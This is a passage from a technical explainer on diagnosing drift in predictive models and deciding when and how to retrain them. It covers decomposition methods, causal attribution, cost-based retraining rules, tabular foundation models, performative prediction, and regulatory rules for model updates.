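Suppose the lender's model predicts that everyone will repay, so its error rate equals the default rate. Group B grows from 50% to 80% of borrowers. Its default rate rises from 10% to 20%, while group A's stays at 2%. Under the formula, group B makes up 68.3% of the shared mix.

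| Step | Share of B | Default rate in B | Error rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 10% | 6.0% | – |
| Change to the shared mix | 68.3% | 10% | 7.5% | +1.5 |
| Change the relationship | 68.3% | 20% | 14.3% | +6.8 |
| Change to the new mix | 80% | 20% | 16.4% | +2.1 |

The changed relationship accounts for 6.8 of the 10.4 points, and the changed mix for the other 3.6. A third group that appeared only in the new data would have no weight in the shared mix, so its errors would count in the last step.

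When records have many fields, there are too many combinations of values to list. Cai and colleagues instead train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. With equal numbers of each, they weight every old record by its predicted probability of being new, and every new record by its predicted probability of being old. Records typical of only one period therefore get little weight.

Each part of the accuracy loss suggests a different repair. Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who has a job, deliberately leaving out education. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the loss to a changed relationship between the inputs and employment. Such a change is a reason to look for a missing field, and adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

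In another test, the training data included only people aged 25 or under. Most of the loss came from unfamiliar cases, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When the training data included some older people but too few, giving them more weight was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. In all these tests the researchers knew the cause in advance, so they knew which repair to try.

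The method doesn't separate changes in behavior from changes in recording. When a loyal subscriber's activity is wrongly recorded as zero, zero activity becomes a weaker sign of leaving, and the method counts this as a change in the relationship between activity and leaving.

Averages can also hide a large loss in one group. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) first test whether any sizable group has lost much accuracy, then look for the fields that could explain the loss. They applied this method to a model that predicts which patients will return to the hospital unexpectedly. The model was trained at an academic hospital and used at one serving mostly poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall, but by 15.4% in a group that made up about two fifths of the new patients.

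The number of emergency visits was the leading explanation for both the changed inputs and the changed relationship. Singh and colleagues note that this combination can mean a field's definition has changed. They found that the two hospitals extracted the visits differently. After they corrected this, the test no longer showed a significant loss from changed inputs in any group.

A negative result from this test is weaker evidence than a positive one. In one simulation with 8,000 records from each source, the test detected a changed relationship in a small group only 56% of the time.

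### Tracing a change to a mechanism

Causal methods try to locate the change more precisely. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, start with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The graph splits the joint distribution into one factor for each variable:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Π P(Xⱼ | direct causes of Xⱼ)

Each factor, the distribution of one variable given its direct causes, is called a mechanism. If a bank's customers get younger and spend less, but people of any given age spend what they did before, only the mechanism for age has changed. To check whether a mechanism has changed, an analyst tests whether its variable still depends on the time period once the variable's direct causes are known.

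The method measures each mechanism's contribution by replacing the old mechanisms with the new ones, one at a time. The size of each contribution depends on the order. In the borrower example, changing the mix first adds 2.4 points to the error rate, and the higher default rate then adds 8.0. In the opposite order, the default rate adds 5.0 and the mix adds 5.4. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore average each contribution over all orders, which gives the Shapley value from game theory.

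| Way of dividing the 10.4 points | Changed mix | Changed default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mix | 3.6 | 6.8 |
| Mix first | 2.4 | 8.0 |
| Default rate first | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Shapley value | 3.9 | 6.5 |

The differences come from how each method treats the interaction between the two changes, so a team shouldn't give much weight to a difference of one or two points.

In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) apply Shapley values to a model's errors. They trained the model to predict deaths in intensive care with data from hospitals in the American Midwest, then tested it in the South. To create a known shift, they had removed some older patients from the training data. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. Adding data on older Midwestern patients reduced the loss by 36.6%, and it worked better than retraining on the 250 Southern patients available.

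These results depend on strong assumptions. Zhang and colleagues assume that the causal graph is right, that the data include every relevant variable, that mechanisms can change independently, and that the old data cover the new cases.

A causal diagram with an arrow in the wrong direction can give a misleading answer. Suppose a disease causes a cough in 80% of patients, and 10% of healthy people also cough. If the disease spreads from 10% to 20% of people, only how common it is has changed. But an analyst who draws the arrow from cough to disease will find two changed mechanisms, because coughing has risen from 17% to 24% and the chance that someone with a cough has the disease has risen from 47% to 67%.

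Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, report further problems from explaining changes in sales figures at Amazon. Results were often unstable with about 30 daily observations per period. With 34 variables and a year of daily data, calculating the uncertainty could take more than ten minutes. They also object to averaging over sequences of changes that can't happen, arguing that if price affects sales, the price should change first in the calculation. The same reasoning would favor "mix first" for the lender.

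Their alternative uses the definition of each figure and adds only the causal links that experts are confident about. Suppose a price rises from $10 to $12 and sales fall from 100 to 90 units, as past data would predict. Revenue rises by $80, which simple accounting splits into a $200 gain from the price and a $120 loss from lower sales. Zhou and colleagues attribute the whole $80 to the price, because customers responded to it as they had in the past. The system covers more than 130 figures and took 1.6 seconds in one example, but it explains changes in business figures rather than model errors.

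Finding a fault doesn't show how much harm it does. In their music-service example, Leest and colleagues added five faults over twelve weeks and estimated how much each repair would help. In week 6, a failed match affected many users, but fixing it would have helped little, while a less noticeable error in payment types did the most damage. Their method missed a sharp loss of accuracy in week 8, when the share of people leaving nearly doubled. That loss would have happened even without the faults.

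The model itself may also have changed. *TRACE* (2026) analyzes how replacing a model changes the error on the original data, and separates the effect of shifted inputs from the effect of unstable retraining.

### An invented case

In an invented example, a group of clinics has 2,000 appointments a day and uses a model to predict which patients won't come. The model's main input is whether the patient has confirmed by text message. Normally 70% of patients confirm, and 5% of those miss their appointment, compared with 25% of the others. Staff phone everyone who hasn't confirmed.

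On Thursday, May 14, an alarm goes off because the unconfirmed share has risen from 30% to 50%. Staff now must make 400 extra calls a day. The manager suspects that the cause is a new clinic that opened on Monday, or patients putting off care because they are short of money.

The logs show that all the data arrived on time, with no blanks. They also show that the messaging supplier installed a new version on Tuesday night, which the supplier described as a change in appearance only.

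Leaving out the new clinic hardly changes the 50%. Patients' ages and reasons for visiting are the same as before, and confirmations through the clinics' app are as frequent as ever. The change affects only text messages. An hourly plot shows a single step at midnight on Tuesday, more than a day after the new clinic opened.

By Friday, staff know which patients came. They take a random sample of 400 patients listed as unconfirmed since the step. If the old relationship still held, about 100 of them would have missed their appointment, give or take 9, but only 68 did. P(Y|X) has changed in the recorded data, and a team that stopped here might retrain the model.

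Instead, staff read the patients' original messages. Of the 400 patients, 160 had replied "ok" or "y," which the new version no longer counts as a confirmation. Eight of those 160 (5%) missed their appointment, compared with 60 of the other 240 (25%). Both rates match the old ones, so the patients haven't changed. The supplier restores the old rule, the clinics correct the records made since Tuesday night, and the model stays as it is.

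### Causes, signs and repairs

Several causes can occur together, so it is worth repeating the tests after each repair.

| Cause | Usual signs | Test that separates it from the others | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or late feed | Blanks, zeros or old values in fields from one source | Compare the data with the source system's own totals | Fix the feed and reload the affected records |
| Redefined field or new recording rule | A step on a release date, often in one field | Apply the old and new rules to the same cases | Convert the records or restore the old rule |
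| New category or product | Values that never occurred before | Leave out the new cases and see whether the change disappears | Add the category and collect outcomes for it |
| Different mix of customers | Several fields change, but not the outcomes of similar customers | Compare outcome rates among cases with the same inputs | None if the model is accurate for every group; otherwise, reweight the old data or collect more |
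| Season | The same pattern at the same time in earlier years | Compare with the same weeks of those years | Add the calendar as an input and correct the monitor's reference period |
| Recession or another change in behavior | A change that also appears in independent sources | Check fresh outcomes, with inputs verified from original documents | Add the missing condition as an input, or retrain on new outcomes |
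| Opponents who adapt | Growing losses among cases the model scored as safe | Investigate a random sample of those cases | Add features that are harder to evade, and retrain |
| New version of the model | Predictions change, but the inputs don't | Run both versions on the same cases | Return to the old version or correct the new one |

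## When should a model be retrained, and on which data?

Retraining is the right repair for only some causes of drift, yet many organizations refit their models every week or month without looking for a cause. The argument for periodic retraining rests on four premises:

1. Human processes change.
2. The change makes a model's predictions noticeably worse.
3. Drift detectors miss the change or report it late.
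4. Training on newer data repairs the model at an acceptable cost.

Human processes mostly change, though some relationships last for a decade or more. Whether the change does noticeable harm depends on the task. Ji and colleagues found noticeable harm within a year in fewer than 10% of their health predictions, and the harm can also be small in retail. In *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) tested ten kinds of model on daily sales at Walmart and weekly sales from online sellers. Each model made forecasts for a year, with refitting that ranged from weekly to never.

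For most of the models, never refitting raised the error of the sales forecasts by less than 5% and cut computing time by about 90%. On the weekly data, refitting less often improved accuracy. On the daily data, forecasts of the range of likely sales, which a store needs to decide how much spare stock to hold, got up to 5% or 6% worse. Zanotti attributes the small losses to stable demand. The frozen models also kept receiving the latest sales as inputs, so they could follow a rise in demand without refitting.

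The most serious reason detectors miss changes is that outcomes are known late, and retraining on a schedule doesn't avoid this delay. A lender that learns after a year whether borrowers have repaid must wait that long to detect a change in defaults or to train on it. Retraining on newer data also doesn't always restore performance. For one of the earlier fraud models, it recovered little of the lost F1 score.

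The argument holds for only some models, so a team has to compare the cost of keeping an aging model with the cost of retraining it.

### A simple interval

Suppose that a model's avoidable losses, meaning those that a newly trained model would prevent, start at zero and grow by d dollars per week each week. After t weeks the model is losing dt dollars a week, so over T weeks the losses add up to dT²/2. Adding the cost of one retraining, c, and dividing by T gives

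average weekly cost = c/T + dT/2

The derivative, −c/T² + d/2, is zero at

T = √(2c/d)

If retraining costs $8,000 and the weekly loss from not retraining grows by $250 each week, the best interval between retrainings is √(2 × 8,000 / 250) = 8 weeks. Inventory managers use a formula of the same form to decide how much stock to order at a time.

| Interval | Retraining, per week | Avoidable losses, per week | Total |
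|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $4,000 | $250 | $4,250 |
| 4 weeks | $2,000 | $500 | $2,500 |
| 8 weeks | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 16 weeks | $500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| 32 weeks | $250 | $4,000 | $4,250 |

The interval doesn't need to be precise. Retraining at half or double the interval the formula gives raises the total cost by only 25%. Because the formula takes a square root, a team would have to misjudge d by a factor of four to make an error that large.

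Late outcomes raise the weekly cost but don't change the best retraining interval. If the newest usable records are 52 weeks old, even a newly trained model is already 52 weeks out of date, which adds 52 × $250 = $13,000 to the weekly cost however often the team retrains.

The formula is a poor guide when change is sudden. Suppose a model causes no losses for months, but about once a year a sudden change costs the company $13,000 a week until the next retraining. The formula still recommends retraining every 8 weeks, at a cost of $2,000 a week averaged over many years, because $13,000 / 52 is $250. But in a year without a change, the $52,000 spent on retraining is wasted. If a change comes right after a retraining, the company loses $104,000 before the next one.

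An alarm that goes off one week after the change costs $13,000 in losses and $8,000 for retraining, or $21,000 a year, compared with $104,000 for the schedule. Each false alarm adds $8,000, so the alarm is cheaper as long as there are no more than ten false ones a year. If it takes eight weeks to go off, it costs $112,000 and the schedule is cheaper. (Both calculations assume that retraining fully repairs the model. The day after a change, there is only one day of new data to learn from.)

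*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) turns this trade-off into a rule. It recommends retraining when

P(shift) > cost of an unnecessary retraining / cost of missing a shift

If retraining costs $8,000 and keeping an outdated model after a shift costs $40,000, the team should retrain once it thinks a shift is more than 20% likely. The paper suggests assuming a higher initial probability of a shift around known events, such as a price change or a product launch, so that less evidence is needed to justify retraining.

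### Schedules against alarms

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared scheduled retraining with retraining triggered by alarms in 3,933 simulated runs. Each artificial stream had 10,000 records, with a change halfway through. Every method could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times, and a new model took effect only after a delay. The table shows average accuracy after the change for a model that was not updated between retrainings.

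| Method | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Alarm when the error rate passes 27% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule did best when the change was sudden or gradual. The error-rate alarm used up most of its retrainings before anything had changed. ADWIN often failed to react to gradual change and left most of its retrainings unused. Alarms did better than the schedule when the change was recurring, but that difference could be due to chance.

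The error-rate alarm's limit was set very low, though. The alarm went off when the average error over the last 200 records passed 27%, and the normal rate was 23.8%. Chance alone typically moves such an average by about 3 points, so 27% is only slightly beyond ordinary variation. When Dasari made new models slower to deploy, this alarm's accuracy after a sudden change rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, because no new retraining could start while one was under way, which blocked many of the false alarms.

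Slow deployment can also disrupt a schedule. With retraining due every 500 records and a delay of 520, every second retraining was skipped.

The choice of retraining method hardly mattered when the model also learned a little from each new record. Accuracy on the artificial data was about 77% with every method, including never retraining. But Dasari tested only a linear model that received each outcome immediately, and a lender can't know outcomes that soon. The study also used real loan and network data, but with artificial changes added, so its results don't show how quickly loan models lose accuracy in practice.

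Retraining in response to alarms did better in *On the Model Update Strategies for Supervised Learning in AIOps Solutions* (2023), which used records from large computer systems to predict failures of disks and computing jobs. Scheduled retraining took place after every period. The next table shows the results for a neural network that predicted disk failures over 18 months.

| Method | Retrainings | AUROC | Computing time for training and detection |
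|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 0 | 0.84 | 7 minutes |
| Every month | 17 | 0.90 | 145 minutes |
| DDM alarm | 4 | 0.90 | 43 minutes |
| STEPD alarm | 10 | 0.90 | 96 minutes |
| PERM alarm | 7 | 0.90 | 207 minutes |

DDM performed as well as monthly retraining with about a quarter as many retrainings. PERM also retrained less often than monthly, but it took longer to run because it trains many extra models to check for drift. It failed with logistic regression, where it raised one alarm in the whole period and scored 0.76, against 0.86 for monthly retraining.

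These detectors had no limit on retraining, so a false alarm couldn't prevent a useful retraining later. They also checked a month of data at a time. These differences from Dasari's setup probably explain much of the disagreement.

Other comparisons are mixed too. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025), retraining after alarms and retraining on a schedule gave similar accuracy, and the schedule clearly beat a fixed model. In *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026), retraining after alarms performed close to daily retraining on artificial, financial and web-traffic data, with a small fraction of the retrainings. It did much worse than daily retraining on heartbeat recordings, because the relationship between signals and labels had changed and the alarm reacted too weakly.

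In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, Valli V and Ji (2026) trained a program to decide when to update a model that predicts late flights. The model's F1 score was 0.21 with the program, against 0.17 when it was updated on every tenth batch, and the program made far fewer updates. But about 17.5% of flights were late, so a rule that calls every flight late would score about 0.30. Both scores are too low for the comparison to show much about when to retrain a useful model.

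### Repairing the probabilities instead

Sometimes a team can adjust a model's probabilities without changing the rest of the model, which is called recalibration. When the number of defaulters doubled in the lender's label-shift example, the odds of default rose by a factor of about 2.1 in both groups, so multiplying all the predicted odds by 2.1 corrects the forecasts. Recalibration can't help if the ranking of borrowers has changed. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore treats the accuracy of the probabilities and the ability to separate cases as two things to track over time.

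Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested a system that automatically decided when to retrain its models. The models chose among options, such as which department should handle a message, and acted on their own when their confidence passed a cutoff. The system did not meet the success criterion the researchers had set in advance. It avoided needless retraining when a change was harmless, but recalibration alone used no more resources. When a change was harmful, rechecking the cutoff on each new window of data was a better way to maintain the promised accuracy.

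### Two methods that count the cost

An ordinary drift detector raises the same alarm whether retraining costs $10 or $100,000. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) presents CARA, a method that takes this cost into account. The paper gives the example of a real estate firm whose customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio apartments change, the firm's model becomes less accurate on average, but its predictions about mansions don't get worse.

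CARA therefore gives more weight to errors on records that resemble the cases awaiting a prediction. For a case q, it computes

expected loss = average of [similarity(q, x) × error on x] over labeled records x

It does this once with the newest records and once with the records the model was trained on. The difference, added up over all waiting cases, is the staleness cost. CARA has three versions:

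- The threshold version retrains when the current staleness cost is too high.
- The cumulative version retrains when the total since the last retraining is too high.
- The periodic version retrains at a fixed interval.

Each version tries many values for its limit or interval on past data and keeps the one with the lowest combined cost of staleness and retraining. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compared them with the lowest-cost sequence of decisions, determined in hindsight. The table shows how far each method's cost was from that minimum, averaged over a range of retraining costs.

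| Method | Electricity prices | Flight delays | Forest types |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARA, threshold | 8% | 6% | 26% |
| CARA, cumulative | 40% | 5% | 28% |
| CARA, periodic | 64% | 5% | 38% |
| Never retrain | 17% | 141% | 189% |
| ADWIN alarm | 286% | 86% | 74% |
| DDM alarm | 157% | 100% | 57% |

CARA's threshold version did well on all three datasets, while the fixed interval that had worked best on past data worked poorly on the electricity data. But the scores depend on CARA's own estimate of staleness, which gives it an advantage. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis say in their abstract that CARA is more accurate than the detectors and retrains less. But on average, the detector ADWIN was at least as accurate as CARA on all three datasets, with 80% on forest types against CARA's 66% to 70%. CARA was more accurate only when retraining took few resources.

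The staleness cost can also overstate the benefit of retraining. It compares the old model's errors now with its errors at the time of training, so it rises when a recession makes defaults harder for any model to predict. Retraining can't reverse that part of the increase.

Regol and colleagues avoid this problem by forecasting how well both the old model and a new one would do. Their method, UPF, minimizes

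total cost = α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods

where α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. With α = 0.1, a retraining costs as much as 10 extra points of error for one period.

UPF fits a linear regression to a table of how past models performed in later periods. The regression predicts a model's error rate from the training period, the test period, the gap between them and a measure of recent shift in the inputs. Because the table is small, the forecasts are uncertain, so UPF treats each one as a range of possible values. Before each period, it works out the total future cost with and without retraining. It chooses the option with the lower 95th-percentile cost, the level that the cost should exceed only 5% of the time.

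The next table shows the results over eight periods of the electricity data. The penalty for retraining is low when α is 0.1 and high when it is 0.9.

| Method | Retrainings, cheap | Accuracy, cheap | Total cost, cheap | Retrainings, expensive | Accuracy, expensive | Total cost, expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPF | 2.5 | 75% | 2.24 | 0.1 | 68% | 2.69 |
| CARA, threshold | 0.3 | 66% | 2.73 | 0 | 65% | 2.78 |
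| ADWIN alarm | 1.0 | 70% | 2.47 | 1.0 | 70% | 3.27 |
| Perfect foresight | 5.6 | 83% | 1.93 | 0 | 66% | 2.68 |

When retraining was expensive, the planner with perfect foresight never retrained, and UPF almost never did. When retraining was cheap, UPF retrained less than half as often as the planner and was 8 points less accurate. Among methods without foresight, UPF had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, though its lead on restaurant and hotel reviews was negligible. On the seventh, flight delays, CARA's threshold version was slightly better.

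Regol and colleagues also give a formula for the largest number of retrainings that could be worthwhile over T periods:

r* ≤ T − √(α/L)

L is the most that the error rate in any period can change when the training data are one period newer. A two-period example shows that the formula is wrong. Suppose L is 4 points of error and each retraining counts as 1 point, so α = L/4. In the first period, the old model's error rate is 4 points higher than a fresh model's. In the second, the old model's error rate is 8 points higher than a fresh model's, and the error rate of a model trained in the first period is 4 points higher.

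The total penalty is 2 points for retraining in both periods, 1 + 4 = 5 for retraining once, and 4 + 8 = 12 for never retraining. Retraining twice is best, but the formula's upper limit is 2 − √(1/4) = 1.5 retrainings.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. The earlier steps correctly show that going from r to r + 1 retrainings reduces the error total by at most L(T − r)². That is less than α when r is greater than T − √(α/L), but the last step has "less than." The proof actually supports

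r* ≤ ⌊T − √(α/L)⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. This gives 2 in the example. A team can therefore use the bound to rule out retraining altogether only if α is greater than LT². UPF doesn't use the formula when it makes decisions, so the error doesn't affect the experiments.

### Recent records or the full history

Once a team has decided to retrain, it has to choose how far back the training data should go. Suppose the lender wants to estimate a default rate that rises by g per month, and it makes m loans a month. If it averages the last W months, its estimate lags behind by gW/2, and chance adds a variance of p(1 − p)/(mW), where p is the default rate. The expected squared error is

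g²W²/4 + p(1 − p)/(mW)

which is lowest at

W = ∛( 2p(1 − p) / (mg²) )

With 100 loans a month and a default rate near 15% that climbs 10 points a year, the best window is about 3.3 months. If the rate climbs only 1 point a year, the best window is about 15 months. With 10,000 loans a month and the faster climb, it is about three weeks. A company with more data should therefore discard old records sooner, which fits the finding by Valavi and colleagues that large datasets lose a greater share of their value.

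Another option is to keep every record but give older ones less weight. If the rate changes steadily, halving the weight every six months gives the same lag and the same random error as an equal average of the last 17 months. A 17-month window excludes loans from a recession three years ago, while the weighted history keeps them at about 1/64 of their original weight, so the two methods differ if similar conditions return.

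Age isn't always a good guide to relevance. In Google's records of computing jobs, *On the Model Update Strategies for Supervised Learning in AIOps Solutions* found large differences between some neighboring days and negligible ones between days almost four weeks apart. The paper therefore also tested a method that trains a small model on each period and weights it by its success on the newest data:

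weight = 0.25 − mean squared error on the newest period

The method drops any model with a squared error above 0.25, the error a model would get by always predicting 50%. On job failures at Alibaba, boosted decision trees reached an AUROC of 0.81 with this method, compared with 0.72 with periodic retraining on a recent window of data. For neural networks, the method did worse than periodic retraining on all three datasets.

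Training on the full history works best when the relationship between inputs and outcome is stable and the fields keep their meaning, as they did in the Boston hospital data once experts had grouped the codes.

### Models that read recent rows

Since 2025, researchers have tested tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, which can adapt to drift without refitting. Such a model is a neural network that its developers train once on a huge number of artificial tables. To make a prediction, it takes in the new case along with a set of labeled rows, called the context. Its parameters stay fixed, so adapting it to drift means replacing those rows.

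*In-context Learning of Evolving Data Streams with Tabular Foundational Models* (Lourenço, Gama and colleagues, 2025) found that TabPFN with a simple memory of past rows beat ensembles of Hoeffding trees on all the paper's drifting benchmarks. *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams* (Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues, 2026) reported a broader test on nine streams. The best model, TabFM, averaged 86.9% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for the adaptive random forest. But TabFM took about 167 milliseconds per prediction, even with a graphics processor, while the forest took about 6 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

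Keeping the newest rows worked as well as more elaborate ways of choosing rows, as long as outcomes arrived immediately. The number of rows kept mattered more than how they were chosen. On weather data, going from 100 rows to 1,000 raised one model's accuracy from 78.8% to 81.8%. On a stream with sudden changes, 500 rows did slightly better than 1,000, probably because the larger memory kept outdated rows longer.

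A team with such a model still has to decide how often to update it. When Verma and colleagues tested one model on smart-meter data, its accuracy was 90.6% when it was updated after every record, 87.5% after every 100 and 71.0% after every 1,000. Late outcomes hurt these models about as much as they hurt the best ensembles.

Part of the advantage may come from the choice of rows. *StreamTab* (2026), which predicts future links in networks, gave the same recent rows to TabPFN and to LightGBM, a decision-tree program refit at every update. TabPFN did better in 35 of 39 comparisons, but the median gain ranged from 0.1 to 2.3 points, depending on the type of test.

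Old rows can also mislead these models. *TabDivER* (2026) notes that when a relationship changes, past cases that closely resemble a new one may have a different outcome. Old rows become useful again if their pattern returns. The method in *Recall or Relearn?* (2026) stores rows from earlier periods and restores them when that happens. In the paper's tests, this worked better than emptying the memory at each change. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that every such model it tested did worse on shifted data, with drops between 0.003 and 0.060. The shifts were mostly between places and social groups, so the results are only indirect evidence about change over time.

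### What retraining can make worse

A model retrained on both old and new records may learn from a column whose meaning changed between them. Suppose the store shortens its "inactive" period from 90 days to 30, then retrains on equal amounts of data from before and after. The model learns that 46.7% of inactive customers leave, but the rate is 60% under the old rule and 40% under the new one. It also learns that 7.1% of active customers leave, when the current rate is 5%.

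It then forecasts about 2,295 departures, compared with 2,925 for the old model and a true figure of 1,900. Because accuracy has improved, the team may not look further, even though recomputing the old flags from purchase dates would remove the error. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) tries to realign fields automatically, using each period's average, spread and skewness. That might well correct a switch from years to months, but it can't detect a new rule that flags the same number of customers.

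Recent data can also be a problem because some outcomes aren't known yet. If the lender trains on three-month-old loans and counts every loan without a default as good, the model learns a default rate of 1.5% instead of 6% because later defaults are missing from the data. Waiting a full year gives correct labels but older data. As a compromise, the lender can predict early defaults and scale them up, as in the earlier forecast of the full-year rate.

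Frequent retraining on a small recent sample can also throw away useful knowledge. In Dasari's loan data, a model that learned from every record was 71.5% accurate without full retraining and 70.2% with scheduled retraining on recent records.

### When a model changes the outcomes it learns from

A prediction can affect the outcome it predicts. If a lender charges more interest to borrowers its model rates as risky, the higher payments may push some of them into default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) is named for this effect and analyzes what happens when a developer keeps retraining a model on the resulting data.

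Write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using that model. Each retraining chooses

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ)

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if

ε < γ/β

where ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, γ how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point, and β how strongly the slope of the loss responds to changes in the data. Each retraining then shrinks the distance to the stable model by at least the factor εβ/γ.

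Suppose 5% of borrowers would default if the lender forecast no risk, and each point of forecast risk adds half a point of defaults through higher interest. With squared error, γ and β are equal here, so the factor is 0.5. A forecast of 6% leads to a default rate of 8%. The lender retrains and forecasts 8%, which leads to a default rate of 9%. The next retraining leads to 9.5%, and the forecast and the default rate eventually settle at 10%. The final forecast is correct, but it causes half of the defaults. If each point of forecast risk added 1.2 points of defaults, the forecasts would keep rising until the lender stopped lending.

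A successful warning has the opposite effect. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with a 40% risk of death, and its model flags anyone above 25%. Doctors treat the flagged patients, which halves the deaths to 20. A model retrained on these records estimates such patients' risk at 20%, so it stops flagging them, and 40 of the next 100 die. The next retrained model flags them again, and the cycle repeats. The convergence proof doesn't apply because the data change abruptly whenever a forecast crosses the cutoff.

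Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this problem in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, using 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They assumed that doctors acted on some of a model's warnings and prevented some of the deaths. After one retraining on the resulting records, a model that predicted hospital deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. A model that predicted deaths also lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital built it after starting to use a model that predicted kidney injury.

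The loss depends on how often doctors follow the warnings and how well the treatment works, and hospitals rarely know either in advance. A hospital can limit the damage by recording every warning and every treatment, so that a later model can distinguish patients who were never in danger from those the treatment saved. But if doctors treat everyone the model flags, the records can't show what would have happened without treatment. A hospital usually can't find out by withholding treatment from a few patients at random, the way a store can withhold its discount from a few customers.

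### Testing and approving a new version

A new version of a model can be worse than the one it replaces, so the team needs to test both on records that neither was trained on. The newest records are the best for this test, but also for training. One compromise is to train the new version on everything except the last month and test both versions on that month. If the new version performs better, the team refits it with the last month included.

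Comparing a retrained model with the old one on a small test set can easily mislead. Suppose that in 1,000 cases, only the old model is wrong on 40 and only the new model is wrong on 30. The new model makes 10 fewer errors, but chance typically shifts this difference by about √70, or 8, so the result is weak evidence. If the counts were 400 and 300 in 10,000 cases, the difference of 100 would be almost four times the typical variation.

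An overall score isn't enough to judge a retrained model. A lender should also check the model's results for each group of borrowers, the accuracy of its probabilities near the approval cutoff, and its results on loans from an earlier recession. The lender can then run the new model alongside the old one without acting on its output, use it for a small share of applications, and keep the old model ready in case something goes wrong.

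Some updates to medical devices used to need fresh approval. The US Food and Drug Administration now lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. Under the agency's final guidance of December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each update, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new submission, though a change outside the plan may need one.

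The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on the market. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The Act also requires developers of these systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. It classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud.
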